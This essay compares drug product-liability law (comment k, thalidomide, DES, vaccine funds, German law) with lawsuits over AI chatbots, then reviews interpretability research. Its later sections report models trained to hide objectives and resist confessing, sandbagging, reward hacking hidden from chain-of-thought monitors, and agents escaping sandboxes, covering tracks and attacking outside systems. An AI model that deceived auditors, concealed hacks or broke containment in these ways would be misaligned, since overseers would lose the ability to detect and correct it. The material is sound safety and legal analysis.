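A patient who proves that a drug injured her may still get no compensation, because the court must also decide whether the company should pay for a danger it did not know about and perhaps could not have known about. Lawmakers and judges have settled this question in several ways, and each rule has left some injured people without compensation.

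### Comment k and the duty to warn

In the 1960s American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California summarised the reasons. A manufacturer can anticipate hazards better than the public. It can insure itself and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, while an injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Strict liability also discourages companies from selling dangerous products. None of these reasons depends on whether the manufacturer understands how its product does harm, so they seem to fit drugs well.

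In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out strict liability in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Comment k to that section makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies. The vaccine often had serious side effects, but the untreated disease was fatal, so selling the vaccine was justified. A company that prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning is not strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The exception also covers new drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, if experience so far justifies selling them.

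*Brown* concerned diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The plaintiff wanted the court to apply California's usual tests, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

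The court unanimously refused, holding that the maker of a properly prepared drug is liable only for failing to warn of dangers that it knew about or that science could reasonably have revealed at the time of sale. The judges feared that a harsher rule would raise prices and deter companies from developing life-saving drugs. They cited the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, whose price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, $8 of which went into an insurance reserve. As the court acknowledged, almost every state already followed comment k at the time, so although the example is good evidence that lawsuits can raise a medicine's price, it is weaker evidence that comment k prevents this.

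The judges admitted that it seemed unjust to protect the makers of thalidomide as fully as the makers of penicillin. But they knew of no way to separate useful drugs from harmful ones without a trial for each, and they thought even the prospect of such trials would deter companies. Thalidomide's later history supports their caution. The FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Brodie, in *Products Liability*, criticised the ruling for giving drug companies "blanket immunity" from strict liability for design.

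The duty to warn concerns a drug's effects, not its mechanism. A company that has seen enough cases of liver failure to suspect its drug must warn doctors, whether or not it can explain the damage. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that a company can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a knowable risk, even if staying silent seemed reasonable to the company. But an injured patient gets nothing under this rule if nobody could have discovered the danger in time, or if the company gave a proper warning.

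### Warnings addressed to the doctor

Under the learned intermediary rule, a company directs its warnings about a prescription drug to the doctor, who decides what the patient needs to know. The judges in *Brown* reasoned that patients get their expectations of a drug from their doctors. If the company warned the doctor adequately and the doctor said nothing, the patient can't recover damages from the company. She can sue the doctor, but she usually has to prove that the doctor was careless.

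The rule assumes that a doctor has weighed the risks for this patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass clinic, where no doctor had considered his case. A federal appeals court held that the company should have made sure people at such clinics got the warning themselves. Medicines sold without a prescription carry warnings addressed to the buyer for much the same reason.

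### What approval does to liability

A company can be liable for harm from a drug even if regulators approved the drug and its label. In 2000 a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell doctors to avoid the riskier way of injecting the drug. A jury awarded her about $7 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the US Supreme Court upheld the award, because a company remains responsible for its label after approval and can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA.

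Federal law requires makers of generic drugs to copy the label of the original brand, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court concluded that patients can't sue them for inadequate warnings. Karen Bartlett sued over the drug's design instead. She had taken the generic painkiller sulindac for a sore shoulder, and a reaction destroyed about 60% of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) the Court overturned the award by five votes to four, because federal law barred the manufacturer from changing either the molecule or the label. The majority rejected the argument that the company could have avoided liability by not selling the drug.

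Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. A patient who took the brand-name tablet may win a case that a patient who took the identical generic cannot bring, because only the brand-name manufacturer had the power to change the warning. Neither manufacturer understood the drug better than the other. An AI developer that runs its own model is in Wyeth's position, because it can change the model or its warnings in a day. It also has no federal approval to use as a defence, though a future licensing law might create such a defence, depending on its wording. Congress has already barred most suits over high-risk medical devices that the FDA has approved in advance, as the Court confirmed in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

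### Germany after thalidomide

German prosecutors put executives of Grünenthal, thalidomide's manufacturer, on trial in 1968. The trial ended in December 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay the families 100 million marks. Parliament then passed a stricter law for later drugs, Chapter 16 of Germany's Medicinal Products Act (*Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*), which has applied since 1978. Section 84 requires the company that put a drug on the German market to pay compensation if the drug kills or substantially injures a patient, whether or not the company was at fault.

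The patient has to show either that the drug, when used as intended, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable, or that the company's information about it was inadequate. The company is liable even if nobody could have discovered the danger. Since 2002, courts have also presumed that the drug caused the injury if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of the case, such as the dose, the timing and the patient's health. Every company must hold insurance or a bank guarantee, so that victims get paid even if it goes bankrupt.

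A DES daughter might have done better under this law than in California, but the law has gaps. The presumption does not apply if something other than a drug could also have caused the injury, so a 70-year-old smoker who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx would probably have to prove causation in the ordinary way. A patient who suffers an accepted, properly listed side effect gets no compensation. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act does not cover less serious injuries, though the EU's new liability directive does. The Act also caps lump-sum payments for any one drug at a total of €120 million, which would have been about €24,000 for each of the roughly 5,000 children thalidomide injured in West Germany. Victims who can prove negligence may sue for more.

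### When nobody knows which company made the drug

Many DES daughters could prove that the drug had injured them but not which company had made it. Some 200 companies had sold DES, mostly made to the same formula, and two decades later the pharmacy records were often gone. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not supplied the tablets.

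Suppose 1,000 women have the same injury and one company sold 20% of the tablets that caused it. That company probably injured about 200 of the women. Under market-share liability it pays 20% of the damages of all 1,000, which comes to the same total as paying the full damages of 200. Each company pays for roughly the harm it did, though nobody finds out which women it harmed.

In *Brown* the court added that each company owes only its own share of the damages. If the companies before the court had sold 80% of the DES, a woman with a $1 million claim could collect at most $800,000. Courts in Iowa and Illinois rejected market-share liability altogether, so a daughter there got nothing unless she could identify the manufacturer. New York accepted a version of it, but in 1991 its highest court rejected the claim of a girl whose injuries stemmed from DES that her grandmother had taken.

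### Paying without a defendant

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had left the United States with only two makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault programme for childhood vaccines. The programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. A table lists recognised injuries and the time within which each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If a claim fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

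The table can also exclude people. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a whooping cough vaccination in 1992. Her parents applied in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the table, and they could not prove causation without the presumption. They then sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars such suits. People injured by covid vaccines had to use a separate, much less generous programme, which by mid-2025 had paid a few dozen of about 14,000 claims.

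Japan applies the no-fault idea to medicines in general. Since 1980, a fund financed by drug companies has compensated patients for serious side effects of most medicines, provided the patients used the medicines properly. The fund can therefore help a patient who suffers a known side effect of a drug whose benefits clearly justified selling it, a case that both the California and the German rules leave out.

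### Which rules fit a language model

Most people who use a language model have no intermediary like the doctor who prescribes a drug. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. Under the reasoning in *Davis*, a developer that offers such advice directly to the public must warn the public directly. A hospital that gives a model to its doctors is closer to a learned intermediary, but only if those doctors have the time and knowledge to question the model's output.

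A useful warning is also hard to write for a product with no list of uses. Lithium's label tells doctors what to measure and when to worry. A notice that a model can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to distrust. A developer can warn about specific patterns it has found, for example that long conversations may reinforce delusions, but someone who is already deluded may be the least able to heed the warning.

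The "reasonably scientifically knowable" standard could be demanding for developers, because they can run far more tests before release than drug companies can. A court could reasonably expect a developer to know what those tests would have revealed.

Developers may argue that they deserve the same protection from design claims as drug companies, because strict liability would hold back a valuable technology. The *Brown* judges distinguished drugs from products like lawnmowers and perfume, which make work easier or give pleasure. A general-purpose model belongs in both groups, since one person may use it to understand a diagnosis and another may use it as a romantic companion. But comment k is for products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery within days by restoring an earlier version. Drug companies also get this protection after years of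 trials and FDA review, and no developer has had to meet a similar requirement.

The ordinary design tests therefore seem a better fit. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule suits opaque products quite well, because the company has to produce comparative evidence about its model and the plaintiff does not have to explain how the model works.

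One company may train a chatbot's model, while another writes its instructions and builds the app, and a third rents out the computers. Market-share liability will seldom be needed, because records usually identify the model. It might be useful if an unidentified agent broke into a hospital's computers, but models, unlike DES tablets, are not nearly identical. Suppose two developers each have half of the market, and their agents attack outsiders in 60% and 1% of comparable tasks, the rates AISI found for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in simulated exercises. Market-share liability would divide the bill equally, although the more dangerous agent probably caused 98% of the attacks.

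A no-fault fund would avoid arguments about design and warnings, and a small levy could finance it. At a billion conversations a day, a hundredth of a cent per conversation would raise $36.5 million a year. Deciding whom to pay would be harder. The vaccine table works because doctors can recognise certain injuries and say how soon they appear. Nobody can yet write such a table for chatbots. Chatbots have so many users that if the fund presumed causation whenever a user died by suicide, it would soon be paying for a large share of all suicides.

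### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts have begun to apply product liability to chatbots, but apparently no jury has yet decided a case about a death or psychological injury. These are the main suits, each with the latest step reported by early December 2026.

| Suit | Alleged harm | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and four other suits against Character.AI and Google | Suicides of teenagers and other harm to them | Settled, January 2026 |
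| *Raine* and other California suits against OpenAI | Suicides, delusions and a killing | Coordinated in February 2026; more filed in October |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | A man's killing of his mother and himself | Judge refused to halt the case, April 2026 |
| Suit over the Florida State University shooting, federal court | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September 2026 |
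| Nine state attorneys general against OpenAI | False claims of safety; misuse of children's data | Filed in June (Florida) and October (eight others) |

Megan Garcia's suit produced the most important ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated fictional characters. According to the order, Garcia alleged that the company's two founders had developed a language model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. She alleged that they then left to start their own company, and that Google later supplied it with computing services and agreed a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to its model. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed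 the app. All the defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the claims were barred by the First Amendment, which protects free speech and would not give a maker of pills the same defence.

Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app could count as a product where the claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes her ruling that Google might be liable as a component maker, partly because it had allegedly built the underlying model and helped to integrate it. The distinction between defects and expressions will be hard to apply. A tendency to agree with delusions, unlike a missing age check, is not clearly a matter of design, because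 it is both a result of training and a pattern in the words.

Google and Character.AI then agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Because no court reached the merits, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such software is a product.

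The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California refuses to apply this test to prescription drugs. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. The referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. But OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and this admission could help later plaintiffs prove that it knew of the risk.

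A judge joined *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines opposed the move. Lawyers have continued to file suits, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, expected three of its October suits to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who, according to Tech Justice Law, had no history of mental illness.

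What OpenAI knew will matter in most of these cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Their estates are suing separately. The federal judge in *Lyons* observed that failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, and that a user's risk of harming himself may differ from his risk of harming someone else, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

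Drug law gives OpenAI only partial support on this point. A drug company has to predict what kind of injury to expect from its product, but not which patient will be injured, and developers can now hardly claim to be surprised that a chatbot might encourage a disturbed person. A warning to users would also have done little for Adams, who was not using ChatGPT, just as the DES daughters had not chosen to take DES.

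The state attorneys general have chosen a claim that is easier to prove. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A state can usually win penalties for deceiving consumers without proving that the deception injured any particular person. It also does not need to prove anything about how the model works internally. However, penalties paid to the state do not necessarily reach the people who were hurt.

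### Bills in Congress and the European directive

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move American law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers that publish certain technical information about a model from civil suits over its errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses it to serve a client. This shield resembles the learned intermediary rule, but a developer's general description of its model may give a doctor nothing comparable to a drug label's results from trials in patients like hers. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

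Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It doesn't cover a model released before December 9, 2026, unless the developer later modifies the model substantially. Liability is strict, and an injured person can claim the whole amount from either the company that sold the chatbot or the company that supplied a defective model inside it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone who loses only money by following a model's tax advice can't claim under it, and neither can someone harmed by free, open-source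 software that its maker supplied outside any commercial activity. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

Under a recital in the directive, information is not a product, so the directive might not cover some of the most common harms from chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column whose writer told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, but had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong answer does not make a chatbot defective either. An injured user would reply that her complaint is about software that gives dangerous answers, much as Garcia's was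 about the app and not the ideas in it. National courts will have to choose between these readings.

### Liability and blame

Matthias already accepted that society can share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so compensating injured people does not close the responsibility gap. Settlements don't establish fault either. The thalidomide trial ended without a verdict, and Garcia's settlement makes it unlikely that a court will decide whether Character.AI's founders ignored a danger that Google had recognised.

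To blame a developer for what its model did, we have to find something that it did wrong while it still had control. The decision to release the model is the obvious candidate. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame her because she chose to drink when she knew that she would be driving. For a developer, the argument would go roughly like this:

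1. The developer knew that it could not explain or fully predict what its model would do.
2. It could foresee that some users would suffer serious harm of a certain kind.
3. It could have tested the model further, restricted its use or waited.
4. The benefits of releasing the model when it did were not great enough to justify the risk.
5. So the developer was at fault in releasing the model, and shares the blame for harm of that kind.

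A developer that releases a model it does not understand is at fault only if it lacks enough evidence about the model's effects. Nobody blames psychiatrists for prescribing lithium without knowing how it works, because they have good evidence of its effects. Thalidomide's makers could not have known how the drug damaged an embryo, but they deserve blame because they let doctors give it to pregnant women without having tested whether it was harmful to embryos.

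The second premise is easier to dispute. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has objected to tracing arguments because people often could not have foreseen where their earlier choice would lead. That may excuse the first developer whose chatbot reinforced a user's delusions, but it is a much weaker excuse for a developer that releases a similar model after reading about the lawsuits. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the system is used. A hospital might reasonably accept a poorly understood system for patients who would otherwise die, as doctors accepted the rabies vaccine, but it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify the same uncertainty in a companion app for 14-year-olds.

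Even if all four premises are true, some people will feel that the developer is being blamed for the wrong thing. The argument implies that two equally careless developers are equally to blame for their carelessness, even if one is lucky enough to have no deaths. But it doesn't identify anyone who wronged Adams by telling her son that she was plotting against him. Nobody is to blame in that sense for what one tablet did to one patient either, and few people find this troubling. A chatbot's message troubles us more because we would blame a person who had written it. That explains why the responsibility gap seems wider for AI than for medicines, but it isn't a good reason to think that anyone besides those who decided to release the model must be to blame for the message.

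## What understanding a model's internals would add

Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, but for almost half a century nobody could explain how the drug caused them. In 2010 a Japanese team that included Takumi Ito and Hiroshi Handa attached thalidomide to tiny beads, mixed the beads with material from human cells and looked at which proteins stuck. One was cereblon, which helps cells mark proteins for destruction. Thalidomide changes which proteins get marked. When the team gave zebrafish embryos a version of cereblon that thalidomide can't bind to, the drug did much less damage, so binding to cereblon very probably causes the defects.

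This gave researchers a target but not a full mechanism. In 2015 the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* still described the steps from target to damaged embryo as unclear. In 2018 two teams found an important step. Thalidomide makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar malformations.

### Before and after cereblon

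Doctors had found thalidomide's later uses well before 2010. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, the first report of its use for a complication of leprosy appeared in 1965, and the first for the blood cancer multiple myeloma in 1999. Chemists looking for stronger effects had also altered the molecule to produce lenalidomide, which went on sale in 2005. The most important safety measure, keeping the drug away from pregnant women, didn't require knowledge of cereblon either.

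The discovery mainly helped with drugs that nobody had tested yet. Researchers learned that lenalidomide and its relative pomalidomide fight myeloma by making cereblon mark two proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos, for destruction. Chemists now design drugs with one end that binds cereblon and another that binds a protein they want to remove, as *Synthesis, biological evaluation and clinical trials of Cereblon-based PROTACs* describes. Before any patient takes a new compound, they can check in a dish whether it destroys SALL4. They can also sort related drugs by structure. *In silico analysis of enantioselective binding of immunomodulatory imide drugs to cereblon* notes that apremilast, approved in 2014, lacks the part of thalidomide that binds cereblon.

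The mechanism also helped explain why some animal tests mislead. Thalidomide deforms the limbs of humans and rabbits but not of rodents, according to *Cereblon-Based Small-Molecule Compounds to Control Neural Stem Cell Proliferation in Regenerative Medicine*. The 2018 work traced much of this difference to small variations in cereblon and SALL4 between species. A company that tested the drug only on pregnant rats might have found no deformed limbs and thought it safe.

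Partial knowledge could be dangerous, though. Thalidomide comes in two mirror-image forms, and researchers concluded in 1979 that only one of them caused birth defects, as *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports. Selling only the other form would have failed to prevent them, because the body converts each form into the other within hours. Even a good explanation doesn't protect patients unless someone acts on it. Babies with thalidomide injuries are still born in developing countries where doctors use the drug for leprosy, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*.

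### Four jobs for a mechanism

The history of thalidomide suggests four ways in which understanding a product can help people hold its maker to account:

- Predicting untested cases: a chemist who knows about SALL4 can pick out a dangerous new compound before it injures anyone.
- Telling a design fault from misuse: cereblon shows that the harm came from the molecule itself at an ordinary dose, and not from contaminated tablets or an overdose.
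- Checking a repair: a company that claims to have made a safer relative of thalidomide can show that it no longer destroys SALL4.
- Showing what the developer could have known: a mechanism tells investigators which test would have exposed the harm, and they can then ask whether that test was available at the time.

Thalidomide's maker could have given the drug to pregnant rabbits in 1957, even though it could not have looked for cereblon. So investigators can sometimes show what a company should have known without relying much on the drug's mechanism.

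For AI models, the corresponding research is interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have tested it on each of these jobs since 2025, with very uneven results.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues had the model read invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so.

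*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as evidence that access matters. The exercise is good evidence that outsiders need more than chat access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability, because a team that can search the training data may find the invented documents without understanding the model's internals.

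The exercise does show why an explanation would be valuable. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They left five of the flaws out of the later stage of training, and the model learned to exploit those too. An auditor who knew the model's objective could have predicted these five, which an auditor with only a list of its known quirks would have missed. Similarly, a chemist who knows about SALL4 can predict the effect of a new compound.

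Having the model continue a text about an AI assistant revealed something useful in 11.4% of attempts in the original exercise, but almost never in the replication. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into "features", or patterns that tend to accompany a recognisable subject. One feature became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. This suggests that these seemingly unrelated habits have a common cause. However, in the original Llama model the same feature was active mostly on technical text, including chemistry. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for and didn't run a new exercise, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

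### Larger and harder audits

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained them not to confess. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

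The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised success to 58.0% without needing access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. The interpretability tools did worse overall, though they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They lowered average success by about four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confessing.

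The tools sometimes found the right evidence, but the agent didn't use it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was already an old, small model by late 2026, might have done better. But researchers had implanted these behaviours deliberately and narrowly, which may make them easier to find than a fault that arises by accident during ordinary training.

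*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported a worse result. Auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five models correctly with access to internals, and two of five once they could also train the models.

Lie detectors trained on one kind of lie can predict poorly on others. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to recognise lies from the internal activity of four language models. They scored the probes on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. The probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training when they had the most data and access to the internals. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and on one kind some were no better than guessing. More access to the internals sometimes lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, plausibly because the probes had learned details peculiar to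 the kind used in training.

Developers most need to predict harms that nobody has seen, and the probes were weakest on those. Knowing about SALL4 helps with new compounds because the protein has the same function in every human embryo. Researchers haven't shown that lying in models has a comparably stable internal cause.

### Whose fault it was

If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the developer may argue that the user manipulated the chatbot. Understanding the model's internals could show whether the advice came from a general tendency, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, or from unusual wording that got around the safeguards.

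So far, behavioural experiments have done more of this work. For example, the replays of AISI's July 2026 incident pointed to a fault in Mythos 5 without anyone reading its weights. *AuditBench* describes a similar case, in which a model gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped the auditing agent find this. When a different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model generated users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

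Interpretability has a clearer advantage when a company might falsify the evidence. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's question with the model's output for a different question. They used a small classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. An auditor who saw only its yes-or-no outputs could do no better than guess, however many questions she asked. Access to the internal layers helped, because the developer then had to fake consistent activity across many layers.

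### A repair that hid the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is risky to treat this text as an explanation of how the model works, because training can shape what the model writes there. During one Google training run, a penalty for "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

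The results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

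Suppose the model had hacked 100 tasks at the start and mentioned about 89 of the hacks in its written reasoning. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects a rise in actual hacks, it would later have hacked 126 tasks and mentioned about 80 of the hacks, leaving about 46 unmentioned, up from 11. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have seen hacking fall by about a tenth when it had risen by about a quarter. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

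In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Written reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of the run. But the episode shows that a developer can remove the evidence of a fault without fixing the fault, so checking a repair requires a measure that the repair did not train the model to satisfy. In this case, Google's reviewers could examine the solutions for signs of hacking. For faults that leave no such signs, the model's internal activity may be the only independent measure.

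The same caution applies to interpretability. If a developer trained a model until a probe no longer detected deception, the model might learn to deceive in a way the probe would miss.

### Release reviews and incident reports

Anthropic has used interpretability in safety reviews before releasing models. In 2025 its researchers suppressed the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, and the model then behaved somewhat worse. They could not have run this check just by talking to the model, and it helps show whether good behaviour in a test will continue in use. According to Claw Times, the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described features linked to concealment and "strategic manipulation" that were active while early versions broke out of restricted environments or hid their tracks.

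Such findings suggest that the conduct was more than clumsiness, but researchers label a feature by looking at where it is active, and the label may be wrong. They could as easily have called the feature in the Llama replication "chemistry".

It is harder to show that examining a model's internals has decided whether it was released. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, which behavioural tests had revealed. In a risk report, Anthropic gives several grounds for thinking that a model could not have undermined its own safety assessment, including an exploratory interpretability investigation, the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and tests of its ability to carry out sabotage. The company seems to treat interpretability as supporting evidence, which is reasonable given the results from *AuditBench*.

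Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed during 2026. In July, according to Forkast, it described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own aims and conduct. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later statement also covered the AISI incident, which may explain part of the change.

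In the same statement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had described both problems in earlier system cards. Those descriptions are stronger evidence of what a developer could have known than any scan of the weights. A company that has published a description of a fault can't easily claim that the fault was undiscoverable, just as a drug company can't if the deaths are in its own trial records. The developer can still argue that it did not foresee how the fault would appear.

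Investigators who want to establish what a company knew therefore need its records and staff at least as much as its model. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR covers transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI allowed much less after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Goyal and colleagues describe, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

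### Amodei's case for interpretability

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for interpretability research in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that a language model's abilities emerge under training conditions that developers set, but developers do not design each ability, so nobody can rule out a dangerous trait by checking the design. Behavioural tests can't fully rule one out either, because a model that had learned to deceive would try to pass them.

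Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would let developers diagnose a problem inside a model, try to fix it through further training, and scan again to see whether that had worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei pointed to rapid progress, including the discovery of about 30 million features in one of the company's mid-sized models, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

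He feared that AI would become very powerful before the scan was ready, so he asked other companies to put more researchers on the problem. He also asked governments to require openness about safety practices and to restrict exports of advanced chips, partly to gain time. He gave a commercial reason too, which was that the law may require a company to explain its decisions in areas such as lending, and an opaque model can't be used there.

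### The sceptics' case

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that researchers had tried for more than a decade to explain neural networks piece by piece, and that one promising method after another had disappointed. Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network often failed basic checks. Sparse autoencoders raised high hopes, but Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025 after simpler methods did better at spotting harmful requests.

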